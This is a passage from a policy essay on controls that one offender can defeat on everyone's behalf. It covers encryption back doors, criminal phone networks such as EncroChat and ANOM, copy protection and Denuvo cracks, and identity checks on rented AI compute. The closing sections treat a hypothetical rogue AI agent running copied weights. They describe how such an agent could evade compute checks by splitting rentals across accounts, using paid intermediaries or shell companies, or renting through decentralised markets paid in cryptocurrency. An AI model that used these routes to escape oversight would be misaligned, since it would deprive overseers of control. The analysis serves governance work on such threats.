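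Schneier and colleagues name Britain and France as countries very interested in mandatory back doors. Even if those two and the United States had all required them, the rules would have covered 399 of the products and missed 466. Some products can also change country. Silent Circle, which sells secure communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. When the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt stopped work that year, other programmers used its code to continue the project in France, Germany and Tanzania.

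The survey concludes that a national mandate would mostly affect innocent users while smart criminals would switch to other products, which combines the burden and futility claims. Its product count is good evidence that substitutes existed, but weaker evidence of how well they worked. The researchers gathered names from blog readers, Wikipedia lists and app stores, and judged quality mainly from marketing material. They do note, however, that foreign products used the same published ciphers as American ones, and a cipher works equally well in any country.

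For stored files, *d* is close to 1, because a person can encrypt a disk without anyone else's cooperation. Encrypting messages is harder because both people need compatible software. A smuggler who installs an obscure German program must persuade the supplier, the driver and the buyer to install it too. The National Research Council expected criminals to make such arrangements within a small circle but to reach everyone else on ordinary telephones, which the police could still tap.

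### A spare key is worth stealing

The mandate's effects on ordinary products fall on people who don't look for a substitute. Abelson and colleagues argue that *exceptional access*, meaning any arrangement that lets officials read encrypted data, makes these users less secure even if every official obeys the law.

Modern messaging services create fresh keys for each exchange and delete them afterwards, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. This is called *forward secrecy*. For the police to read those messages, somebody has to keep a key that opens them, and a thief who steals that key can read them too. The usual precautions are to store such a key offline or divide it among several holders, but both are hard to combine with the rapid access that police want. The access system would also make a vast number of products more complex, and each addition can interact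 with existing features to create new flaws. Investigators do not want suspects to notice when the system is in use, and this secrecy would make the flaws harder to find.

Telephone networks already provided some evidence that built-in wiretapping functions create security risks. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the wiretapping function of a Vodafone switch. Abelson and colleagues also report that when the US National Security Agency tested switches built for government-mandated wiretapping, it found security problems in every one.

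A budget for the escrow system leaves out this kind of cost. If, to use invented figures, thieves stole a master key once every 20 years and each theft cost 100 million users an average of $100, the expected loss would be $500 million a year, about thirty times what NIST expected to spend on running Clipper's offices. The system would still look cheap in most years, because users would lose nothing.

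The largest test so far came in 2024, when American officials discovered that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US telephone companies. A 1994 federal law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to build wiretapping capabilities into their networks. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also confirmed that the hackers had copied some information that was subject to law-enforcement requests under court orders.

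That confirms part of the warning. Information about court-ordered surveillance is especially valuable to a foreign spy agency because it may reveal which of its agents the FBI is watching. But the officials did not say that the hackers entered through the wiretapping systems. In August 2025, American and allied agencies said such intruders mainly exploited known flaws in routers and other network equipment. Telephone companies keep call records for their own purposes, so much of the theft could have happened without a wiretapping mandate.

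In December 2024, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, urged senior officials and politicians, as likely targets, to use only messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, in which the keys exist only on users' devices. A mandate for exceptional access would have to change these apps.

### The telephones that criminals bought

Smart criminals do not always choose well when they switch. EncroChat, a company operating in Europe, sold modified phones with no camera, microphone or GPS, and with a PIN that erased everything on them. According to the EU police agency Europol, a phone cost about €1,000 and service cost €1,500 for six months, which comes to about €4,000 for the first year. Good encrypted messaging apps were available free, so no ban had driven these customers to EncroChat. They paid for features that a free app lacked and, presumably, for a network that their suppliers and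 buyers already used.

French investigators found the company's servers in France and, in spring 2020, used them to send software to the phones. The software copied messages on the devices, so the police did not need to break the encryption in transit. In June 2023, Europol and the EU's judicial agency, Eurojust, reported that police forces had used the messages of about 60,000 users to make 6,558 arrests and seize €740 million in cash and more than 100 tonnes of cocaine. That is about one arrest for every nine users, although some of those arrested may not have owned one of the phones.

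Many EncroChat customers moved to a Canadian competitor, Sky ECC, which had about 170,000 users worldwide. By mid-February 2021, Belgian, French and Dutch investigators were monitoring about 70,000 of those users. Belgian authorities made 48 arrests on the first day of raids that March and reported seizing 17 tonnes of cocaine.

Some of Sky's customers then turned to a third service, ANOM, which the FBI was secretly running. After an earlier network, Phantom Secure, was closed in 2018, an informant who had been developing a secure phone for criminals had offered it to the FBI. With the informant's help, the FBI and the Australian police added a master key that was attached to every message and let them decrypt it. This was much like key escrow, except that the customers did not know. After the raids on Sky, the number of active ANOM users roughly tripled, to about 9,000. When the police revealed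 the operation in June 2021, Europol reported that ANOM had supplied more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups, and that the police had read 27 million messages. The police had made more than 800 arrests and seized over eight tonnes of cocaine, 250 firearms and $48 million in various currencies.

These cases are the best evidence against the claim that determined offenders can always obtain an equally good substitute. The cipher may have been excellent, but a criminal who bought one of these phones also had to trust the company that sold it, its servers and its software updates. Tens of thousands of offenders relied on a few companies, so the police only had to infiltrate those companies. For many customers, the expensive specialist phone proved more dangerous than an ordinary phone with a free app.

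But these successes do not support mandated access for everyone. The police penetrated EncroChat and Sky ECC without requiring any maker of ordinary phones to weaken its products, and the intrusion mostly affected a group with an unusually high share of criminals. The successes also do not show how safe specialist services are on average, because the public hears about a network only after the police have broken it.

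After police took down another service, Ghost, in September 2024, Europol said that criminals had responded to such operations by spreading out across less-established and custom-built tools. Police gain much less from the same effort against a network with a few thousand users than they did from EncroChat.

### Careless offenders

Officials have long argued that many criminals won't bother to switch to encryption that avoids the controls. The National Research Council reported that senior members of the Clinton administration accepted that they could not stop careful criminals from using unescrowed encryption. They were targeting careless criminals, who use whatever is at hand and might forget that the police could listen to their "secure" telephone. If strong unescrowed encryption became common, even careless criminals would have it.

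The National Research Council compared two imaginary telephones to show how defaults affect the use of encryption. The first encrypts a call automatically whenever the other person's telephone can do so too, while the second encrypts only if the user chooses it. The Council expected far fewer secure calls on the second, because people, including criminals, tend to keep default settings. This lowers *s* in the inequality.

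Schneier and colleagues accept that a mandate would catch criminals who are too stupid or lazy to switch, but argue that such people make other mistakes and that the police could catch them anyway. They offer no data for this, and whether they are right probably depends on the crime. A drug dealer has to meet customers, move goods and handle cash, all of which can leave evidence. Someone who collects images of child abuse may never leave the house, and the files may be the only evidence.

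There is good reason to think carelessness is common among people who commit that crime. Large platforms have scanned uploads for known abuse images for years, and have said so publicly. Yet in 2023 the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects the platforms' reports, received more than 36 million reports. The number of offenders was much lower, since many reports concern the same few images and some people share them in outrage, but a great many people still sent illegal material through services that were known to check for it.

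Most of these reports came from services whose operators could read what users sent. In December 2023, Meta began encrypting personal messages on Messenger end to end by default, so even careless offenders there now get protection that once took effort. This makes the officials' reply stronger than it was in the 1990s.

Police forecasts about encryption deserve more caution. Abelson and colleagues recall that an FBI unit warned in 1992 that within three years encryption would leave at most 40% of wiretaps intelligible. This did not happen, and the police have since gained many other sources of information, such as location records and data that companies store unencrypted.

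### Apple's backups and Europe's private messages

The British government can issue a *technical capability notice*, which orders a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national-security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple one. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the dispute is about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage. When the setting is on, the encryption keys stay on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the protected data even if a court orders it to. Apple withdrew the setting from British users in February 2025, after receiving the notice.

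The government had refused for almost two years to confirm or deny that the notice existed. The judges rejected its claim that confirmation would harm national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that they said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and users outside Britain could still turn the setting on in late November.

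The argument about careless offenders gives little support to this order. Users must turn on Advanced Data Protection themselves, so careless offenders mostly never had it, and Apple could already hand over their backups. The order helps mainly with people who were careful enough to find the setting but not to encrypt their files with another program before uploading them. Law-abiding British users, meanwhile, have lost a defence against anyone who breaks into Apple's systems.

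The European Union's dispute concerns messages that apps encrypt by default. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would let authorities order messaging services, including those with end-to-end encryption, to detect abuse material. An end-to-end encrypted service can't read messages in transit, so in practice it would have to install software on users' phones that checks images before they are encrypted, which is known as *client-side scanning*. This needs no spare key, but every user's phone would run the check, and an attacker or a later government might make it search for something else. An offender could avoid the check by first encrypting a picture in a separate program, as PGP users could have done with Clipper, but the millions of reports from platforms that openly scan suggest that many would not.

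The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted services. Two years later, member state governments agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning and let companies continue to scan voluntarily. This would spare users of services that choose not to scan, but offenders can use those services too.

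## Copy protection: when one break serves everyone

Encryption protects a message from everyone except its recipient. Copy protection has to guard a song, film or game against the recipient too, because any paying customer might be the one who makes illegal copies. Publishers call this technology *digital rights management*, or DRM. It usually works as follows:

1. The publisher encrypts the file, so a copy is useless without the key.
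2. A company that wants to make a player signs a licence, promising to hide the key and enforce the publisher's rules, such as a limit of three devices.
3. When the customer presses play, the player checks the rules, decrypts the file and sends the result to the screen or speakers, but does not let the customer save a decrypted copy.

The last step requires the key to be on a machine that the customer owns. The player can disguise the key, but a skilled owner can examine every part of the machine until they find it. In 1999, about three years after the first DVDs went on sale, programmers released DeCSS, a program that decrypts them. They had found a key that one software player failed to hide properly. Even if a player hides its key well, anyone can record the sound from the speakers.

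### The darknet argument

Four Microsoft engineers worked out what follows from this in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share copied works, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.) They made three assumptions:

- Some users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
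- Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link users to one another.

If these hold, a few experts will defeat the protection or get hold of a copy that never had any, and everyone else can download the result with no skill at all. Suppose a film has a million buyers and its protection stops 99.999% of them from copying it. The remaining ten can each make an unlocked copy, and one copy is enough to supply the world, so only the most capable of them has to succeed. A gun buyer who gets around a background check obtains only one gun, and the next offender has to get around the check again.

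Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if it is "break once, break everywhere", meaning that a method for defeating one player works on all the others. DVD encryption was weak, and people spread the DeCSS code, which broke it, on websites and even T-shirts. In a stronger system, each player would need a separate attack. But the extra strength makes little difference to piracy if people can share the films, since a single broken player can unlock every film it plays.

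The argument depends on how quickly copies travel. If everyone could get any file instantly, even sophisticated protection would be useless. If people could share only within small, isolated groups, each group would need its own expert to break the protection, so even weak protection would be highly effective. Most real networks are somewhere in between, so protection can delay the spread of copies.

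The engineers expected the law to slow the spread more effectively than technology. Courts had already shut down Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, whose users stored the songs themselves but relied on a central index to find them. Later networks had no central index, but most of their files came from a small number of users, whom lawyers could identify. The engineers thought that if lawsuits closed every worldwide index, friends would still share privately and popular works would still spread. But worldwide indexes survived. The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site that opened in 2003, stayed online after the men behind it were convicted in 2009.

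They concluded that the darknet competes with businesses. A song sold without protection is as useful as the free copy, but protection makes it less useful. Stronger protection could therefore reduce sales, and a seller would do better to compete on convenience and low prices.

### What streaming did to piracy

Music sales in the United States fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7.7 billion in 2009, and the record industry blamed piracy. Worldwide, revenue reached its low point of about $13 billion in 2014, according to the industry body IFPI. By 2024 it had recovered to almost $30 billion, before adjusting for inflation, and more than two-thirds of it came from streaming. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel (2015) found that Spotify use displaced both piracy and paid downloads, so that streaming left the industry's revenue roughly unchanged at the time.

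A dispute between Apple and the American network NBC gives cleaner evidence that legal availability affects piracy. In December 2007, NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's iTunes store. Brett Danaher and colleagues (2010) compared them with programmes from rival networks that stayed on iTunes, and found that the withdrawal increased piracy of NBC's programmes by about 11%. The programmes were just as easy to pirate as before, but people could no longer buy them on iTunes.

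Streaming supports the engineers' advice about convenience more than their advice to drop protection. Spotify and Netflix both encrypt what they send, but most subscribers rarely notice, because they can log in on a new phone and find everything there. Video has become less convenient as studios have divided their films and series among competing subscriptions. MUSO, a company that tracks piracy, counted 130 billion visits to piracy sites in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024, with television the largest category. Other causes may have contributed, and visits do not measure lost sales, but the increase suggests that streaming had not solved the problem.

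### The discs that installed a rootkit

In 2005, certain music CDs from Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, also put software on customers' computers. On 31 October, the security researcher Mark Russinovich reported finding a *rootkit*, software designed to hide an intruder's presence, on his own computer. It had come from one of these CDs.

Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* analyses the two copy-protection systems that Sony BMG used. XCP was on more than 4.7 million discs, and MediaMax on over 20 million. When a customer put a disc into a Windows computer, the computer automatically ran a program that, once installed, stopped other software from copying the music. XCP also hid any file with the right kind of name, including its own, so malicious programs could use it to hide. Virus writers were doing so within weeks. MediaMax copied part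 of itself onto the computer before showing the customer a licence agreement, and left it there even if the customer declined. Both systems secretly sent information about the customer's use back to the companies behind them. The tools Sony BMG issued to remove the software opened new security holes.

Anyone who wanted to copy the music could hold down the Shift key while inserting the disc, which kept the software from loading, or cover the disc's outer edge with a felt-tip pen. Most pirates didn't need either trick. Halderman and Felten point out that every commercially valuable song was on file-sharing networks by the day of its release, so anyone who downloaded the album illegally got the music without the rootkit. They think the real aims were to stop customers from copying discs for friends and to give the label more control over uses it could charge for, such as putting songs on an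 iPod.

Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs and faced class-action lawsuits. In January 2007, it settled with the US Federal Trade Commission. The settlement required it to exchange discs and pay customers up to $150 each for computer damage caused by trying to remove the software, according to the FTC's *CDs’ Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*.

### The ban on breaking locks

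American law also restricts people who examine such software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, bans bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, as well as making or supplying tools to do so. The ban can apply even to people with a lawful reason to bypass the lock. Because software is copyrighted, the ban can also cover the programs inside a printer or a tractor.

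In 2003, when J. Alex Halderman was a graduate student, he published the Shift-key trick, and SunnComm, the maker of MediaMax, announced that it would sue him under the DMCA. It backed down a day later. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Halderman later discovered flaws in the Sony BMG discs before the scandal broke, but delayed publishing them for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA. Customers kept playing the discs in the meantime. In the inequality, the harm from this delay is part of *D*, the extra harm from hampering defenders.

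The law has exceptions for security testing, but researchers found them too narrow to rely on. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions. One for good-faith security research took effect in 2016, and the Librarian widened it in 2018. Other exemptions let owners repair cars, tractors, phones and household appliances. A 2024 exemption covers commercial food equipment, including the soft-serve ice-cream machines that restaurants had struggled to fix without the manufacturer.

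These exemptions permit bypassing a lock, but not supplying the tools to do it. A farmer may therefore be allowed to unlock a tractor's software for a repair, while a company that sold the farmer a program for the job could be breaking the law. Few farmers can write such a program themselves. Courts have limited some uses of the ban, including rejecting attempts in 2004 to use it against makers of compatible printer cartridges and garage-door remotes. But a small repair business can rarely afford a court case to find out whether it is breaking the law.

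### What happened when labels removed protection

In April 2007, EMI became the first of the four major labels to remove DRM from all its music downloads. The other three did not do so completely until April 2009, which created something close to an experiment. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used the two-year gap to compare EMI's albums with those of the other labels. The sample contained 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before EMI's change.

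Zhang subtracted the change in other labels' digital sales from the change in EMI's, to remove trends that affected every label, such as the growth of online shopping. Zhang also allowed for lasting differences between albums and for each album's current popularity in physical shops. On this measure, removing copy protection increased digital sales by about 10%.

Nearly all of the increase came from obscure music. Sales rose by 24% for albums that had sold fewer than 100,000 copies in their first three years, and by 30% for those that had sold fewer than 25,000. In the published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, the increase for low sellers is 40%. Zhang found no significant effect on albums that had sold more than a million copies, but plausible values ranged from a drop in sales of about a third to a gain of almost a quarter, so protection could still have helped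 the biggest sellers.

Zhang argues that customers bought more mainly because friends could now share songs, which helped them discover music, rather than because an unlocked song works on more devices. To test this, Zhang looked at older albums that EMI's artists had made for other labels. These albums had not changed, but sales of the less popular ones also rose, as one would expect if people heard an artist through a friend and then bought more of that artist's work.

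The comparison has some weaknesses. EMI's unlocked songs on iTunes also had better sound quality and, when bought individually, at first cost more, so customers were not responding only to the removal of DRM. The other labels began selling part of their catalogues without protection on Amazon in late 2007, which would make EMI's advantage look smaller than it was. But it is hard to explain by sound quality why the gains were concentrated among obscure albums, since better sound should have attracted buyers of hits as well.

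### What happened when hackers broke protection

The result is different for video games. Many publishers use Denuvo, a system that adds hard-to-remove checks to a game's program. A *crack* is an altered copy in which the checks no longer work. William Volckmann (2024), an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and December 2022.

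Hackers might choose the most popular games to crack, which would skew a simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games. Volckmann found that a game's popularity, price and genre did not predict how soon it was cracked, TechSpot reports, so he could treat the timing as random and compare games cracked early with those cracked late. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he estimated sales from user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the pattern.

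WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game loses about 20% of its total revenue if a crack appears in the week of release, 5% if it appears after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve.

A simple model reproduces these figures. Suppose that a crack always reduces later sales by 20%, and that the revenue a game has yet to earn halves every three weeks. A crack at week *T* then costs the publisher

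20% × 2^(−*T*/3)

of total revenue. I chose the three-week halving to fit the estimates for release week and week six, but the formula also gives only 1.25% for week twelve, which agrees with Volckmann's result.

A hypothetical game would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it. A crack in release week would cost the publisher $10 million and one at week six would cost $2.5 million, so six weeks of protection are worth $7.5 million even though the protection eventually fails. By week twelve, only about $600,000 is left to protect. Denuvo charges by subscription, as McNally (2026) explains in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, and many publishers remove it within months. Volckmann thought there was little justification for keeping it beyond three months.

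The value of this delay depends on cracks taking weeks, but in 2026 many came sooner. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that the hacker voices38 cracked Capcom's *Pragmata* in only a month, and that protection on a new Lego Batman game was cracked almost as soon as the game came out. Other hackers had developed a bypass that leaves Denuvo in place but intercepts its checks and returns the expected answers. Players who use it have to turn off some Windows security features, which makes the free copy much less attractive than the paid one.

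So few people can break Denuvo that stopping one of them could restore some of the delay before new games are cracked, though cracks already in circulation would remain. In September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 under section 1201 over 26 games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) notes that the company did not know the hacker's name and would probably ask Reddit, Discord and Steam's owner for account details. The hacker replied that everything would "continue as normal". But a group behind the other bypass reportedly disbanded that month after a member cited concern about legal action, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026).

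### Why protection can help games and hurt music

Zhang estimated the net effect of removing protection, including any sales it had been driving away. But Volckmann compared Denuvo games only with each other, so his results leave out anyone who refused to buy a game because it had Denuvo. Some players do refuse, often because they believe Denuvo slows their computers down, though the evidence on that is disputed. If Denuvo put off more than a fifth of potential buyers, a publisher would lose money by using it even if nobody ever cracked the game.

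The products also differ. DRM on music downloads barely delayed piracy, because the same songs were sold on unprotected CDs that anyone could copy on the day of release. A new computer game may have no unprotected version, so pirates have to wait for a crack. Games also earn much of their revenue in the first weeks, whereas the albums in Zhang's sample were already on sale before the labels changed their policy, and some dated from the 1970s. An old jazz record gains little from a month's protection, but it may find new buyers if listeners can easily share its songs.

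### Delay and irreversible release

The same reasoning applies to any control that one successful offender can defeat on behalf of everyone else. Suppose that the control prevents an amount *p* of harm each week until somebody breaks it in week *T*, and nothing afterwards. If it costs compliant actors *b* a week and stays in force for *L* weeks, it is worthwhile when

*p·T* > *b·L*.

A control that prevents $5 million of harm a week and costs $1 million a week is worth having while it works. If it fails after ten weeks, it has prevented $50 million of harm at a cost of $10 million. But if the authorities keep it in force for two years, the cost rises to $104 million while the benefit stays at $50 million. Even a short delay can prevent most of the harm when the harm is greatest at the start, as with lost sales of a new game, but it may achieve very little when the harm comes later.

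Release also can't be undone. A publisher can remove protection from a game at any time, but can't restore it to copies people already have. While the effects of release are uncertain, waiting has value beyond the harm it prevents in the meantime, because it keeps both choices open. That value depends on whether anyone uses the time to learn what release would do or to prepare for it, and on how soon someone else releases a copy.

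## Identity checks on rented computing power and tracking of AI chips

A rogue agent that has a copy of a model's weights still needs processors to run them. Identity checks would make those processors harder to rent, and chip tracking would show where they are.

### How a check would work

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer identification for AI compute in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme targeted the training of the most advanced models. The US government would set a compute threshold high enough to spare most developers and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report those who seemed high-risk.

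Three months later, the Commerce Department proposed a rule with a wider reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the agency that runs US export controls, dealt with companies that rent out servers on which customers can run their own software. It had four main parts:

- *Who is checked.* Providers would verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. An account doesn't reveal whether its holder is foreign, so in practice providers would have to ask everyone something.
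- *What is recorded.* The executive order of 2021 behind this part of the rule called for names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses from which customers logged in.
- *What is reported.* Providers would tell the government when a foreign customer rented compute to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.
- *What triggers refusal.* Each provider would need a procedure for refusing or closing accounts that it couldn't verify. The Commerce Secretary could also restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country, after finding a pattern of malicious use.

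The identification requirement applied to any amount of compute, but the requirement to report AI training applied only above a minimum. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal left the Secretary to define a "large" model. A second executive order, from October 2023, had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

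Most companies that responded to an earlier notice expected such controls to be burdensome, and some thought they would fail because malicious users were "savvy enough to avoid identity verification", as the Bureau of Industry and Security summarised it. The companies also reported that providers had no common practice for checking identity, but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Asking for a means of payment is already a weak identity check, since a bank has usually verified the holder of a payment card.

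President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. Since then, US policy on rented compute has mostly been about China.

### The rules of 2026

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the controls on selling certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, including customer identification. The buyer must have "rigorous" procedures to keep prohibited parties, such as military users, from reaching the chips over the internet. The exporter must also list any intended remote users located in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other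 places.

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could still rent the same chip in a third country, because the bureau did not consider providing computing power over a network to be an export. It gave this advice in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let the bureau regulate such access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

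Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act spoke almost entirely about foreign governments. The debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) comes close to discussing rogue agents only once, when Representative Michael Baumgartner gave "systems that evade human oversight" as an example of what adversaries might train. The offender in his example is still the foreign customer. The bill covers access by a "foreign person", a term that does not include an AI agent without an owner.

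A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced on 26 June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. US law generally forbids providers to hand customers' records to the government, so a company that reports a suspect customer currently takes a legal risk. A press release from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), describes reporting under the bill as voluntary, but also quotes the co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, saying the bill will require companies to verify their users. A draft Gottheimer prepared in January, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would have made identity checks on foreign customers compulsory.

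Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department introduced a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The rule regulates the chips rather than the renting of computing power. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect owners, according to the text quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to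 place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s.

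| Measure | Position in 2026 | Whose identity matters | Minimum compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed cloud rule of January 2024 | Basis for its AI-training reports revoked in 2025 | Foreign customers | None for identification |
| Chip-export rule | In force since January | Remote users of chips sold to China and Macau | None for the list of remote users |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January | Foreign persons | Left to the Commerce Department |
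| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June | Customers linked to US adversaries | None; reporting is voluntary |
| Overseas data-centre rule | In force since November | Companies tied to Macau and embargoed countries | About 760 H200s |

Most of these measures target China rather than rogue agents. A rule that screens customers by where they are headquartered may considerably hinder a Chinese AI company, but it would not stop a rogue agent that rents computing power through an account in the name of a small Ohio firm.

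### A threshold far above one agent

A rogue agent running on a few chips would also fall far below the thresholds. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip at full speed would need more than 3,000 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 order. Eight chips would need about 400 years. The order counted only training, and an agent that downloads a finished model doesn't have to train anything.

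Some useful models run on one processor, and larger ones need several. If each copy of an agent needed eight H200s, about 95 copies could run in one data centre before it reached the November threshold, even if the rule applied to them. Copies can also work from different cities and send each other short messages, whereas chips training a model need to exchange results constantly.

A check could cover small rentals too, but the burden would grow quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that cloud companies have a million customers, that 500 of them rent more than 760 chips, and that each check costs $200. Checking the 500 would cost $100,000, while checking everyone would cost $200 million. If the substitutes for rented compute are good enough that *s·d* is 0.9, the wider check pays for itself only when rogue agents and other offenders would otherwise do more than $2 billion of harm through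 rented machines. The narrower check would pay for itself above $1 million of harm, but only if that harm came from customers above the 760-chip threshold.

Providers could ask for more proof of identity as a customer rents more computing power. An agent might then divide its rentals among many accounts and providers, much as money launderers split large deposits to stay below the sum that banks must report. Providers would have to share records to see the total, but they compete with each other and owe their customers confidentiality.

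### What a refused agent could do

An agent could instead pay somebody to open an account, or work through a shell company. The trade in restricted chips suggests that such arrangements are hard to detect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, has faced allegations that it helped to supply restricted chips to China. It also describes a New York Times investigation which found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or assemble H200s, and that some of the companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to military suppliers. Officials had reason to examine these large transactions closely, whereas a freelancer who rents eight GPUs would attract much less attention.

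But an agent that uses an intermediary depends on a person whom the law can reach. Someone who rents machines for an agent may not know what is running on them, and so can't usefully control it. The police can still question that person, trace the payments and have the account closed. The intermediary may also take the money, lose interest or become suspicious. Buyers in the Chicago gun market had similar problems with brokers, even though nearly every seller there was dealing with another human being.

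Someone who rents from a provider in a country with laxer rules doesn't need a front. Companies commenting on the US proposal warned that restrictions would drive foreign customers to foreign providers, which would cost American firms business and leave US investigators with less information. The November rule partly closes this route for Chinese companies because it applies to American chips wherever they are. Police investigating a rogue agent have no comparable rule to rely on.

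An agent might also rent spare GPUs from their owners through a decentralised market. Some of these markets accept cryptocurrency and require little or no identification. They suit an ownerless agent better than the other routes because it can use them without a bank account or a human partner. But the hardware varies, its many owners may switch it off, and connections between machines are usually much slower than those inside a data centre. These problems are minor for an agent that fits on one machine but serious for a model spread across dozens of chips.

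So *d* depends on how much compute the agent wants. For one small copy, an anonymous rental may be nearly as good as an account with a large cloud company, which puts *d* close to 1. For 10,000 fast chips in one building, no market of hobbyists and small data centres offers anything similar. A check on renting therefore makes the most sense against an agent that needs a lot of compute to do serious damage, and makes little sense against one that can do its damage from a single machine.

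### Could legitimate compute be locked down?

In 2024, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI, disagreed over whether legitimate computing power could be locked down if rogue agents began to spread. This matters because a check that looks futile today might work in an emergency, when governments would accept much heavier burdens.

The case for a lockdown rests on how few companies supply cloud computing and advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have around 60% of the world's cloud market, and a handful of companies design nearly all the advanced chips. A government could reach most rented AI compute by contacting a few dozen firms. Those firms would have reason to cooperate, since no provider wants to be known for hosting a rogue agent. A government trying to freeze Chicago's underground gun market would have no comparable group of firms to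 contact.

However, a rogue agent doesn't need most of the market. If it needs a thousandth of the world's compute and 98% of providers refuse it, the other 2% is more than enough. Providers would also have to recognise the agent. A machine running an open model for a rogue agent looks much like one running the same model for a software company, and a provider can't easily inspect a customer's work without breaking its privacy promises. Refusing everyone whose identity is uncertain would be easier, but it would immediately stop a lot of ordinary business.

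Identifying customers in advance makes a lockdown more practical, because the provider can suspend only the few hundred it can't account for. If it has only email addresses, it must either suspend nearly everybody or check customers first, which could give a rogue agent time to move. This is a reason to collect records in normal times, even if they catch almost nobody. It applies only if the emergency comes before the agent has enough machines, including stolen ones, to operate without renting.

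### What identity checks did to money laundering

Banks make similar checks on a much larger scale. Anti-money-laundering rules require them to identify their customers, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. The United States began building this system in 1970, and an international body, the Financial Action Task Force, has spread similar rules worldwide since 1989.

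In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that criminals generate about $3 trillion a year and that the authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, or roughly 0.1%, as a result of anti-money-laundering rules. He put the cost of compliance at more than $300 billion, about a hundred times the amount recovered. If these estimates are right, the rules burden law-abiding people and do little to stop criminals.

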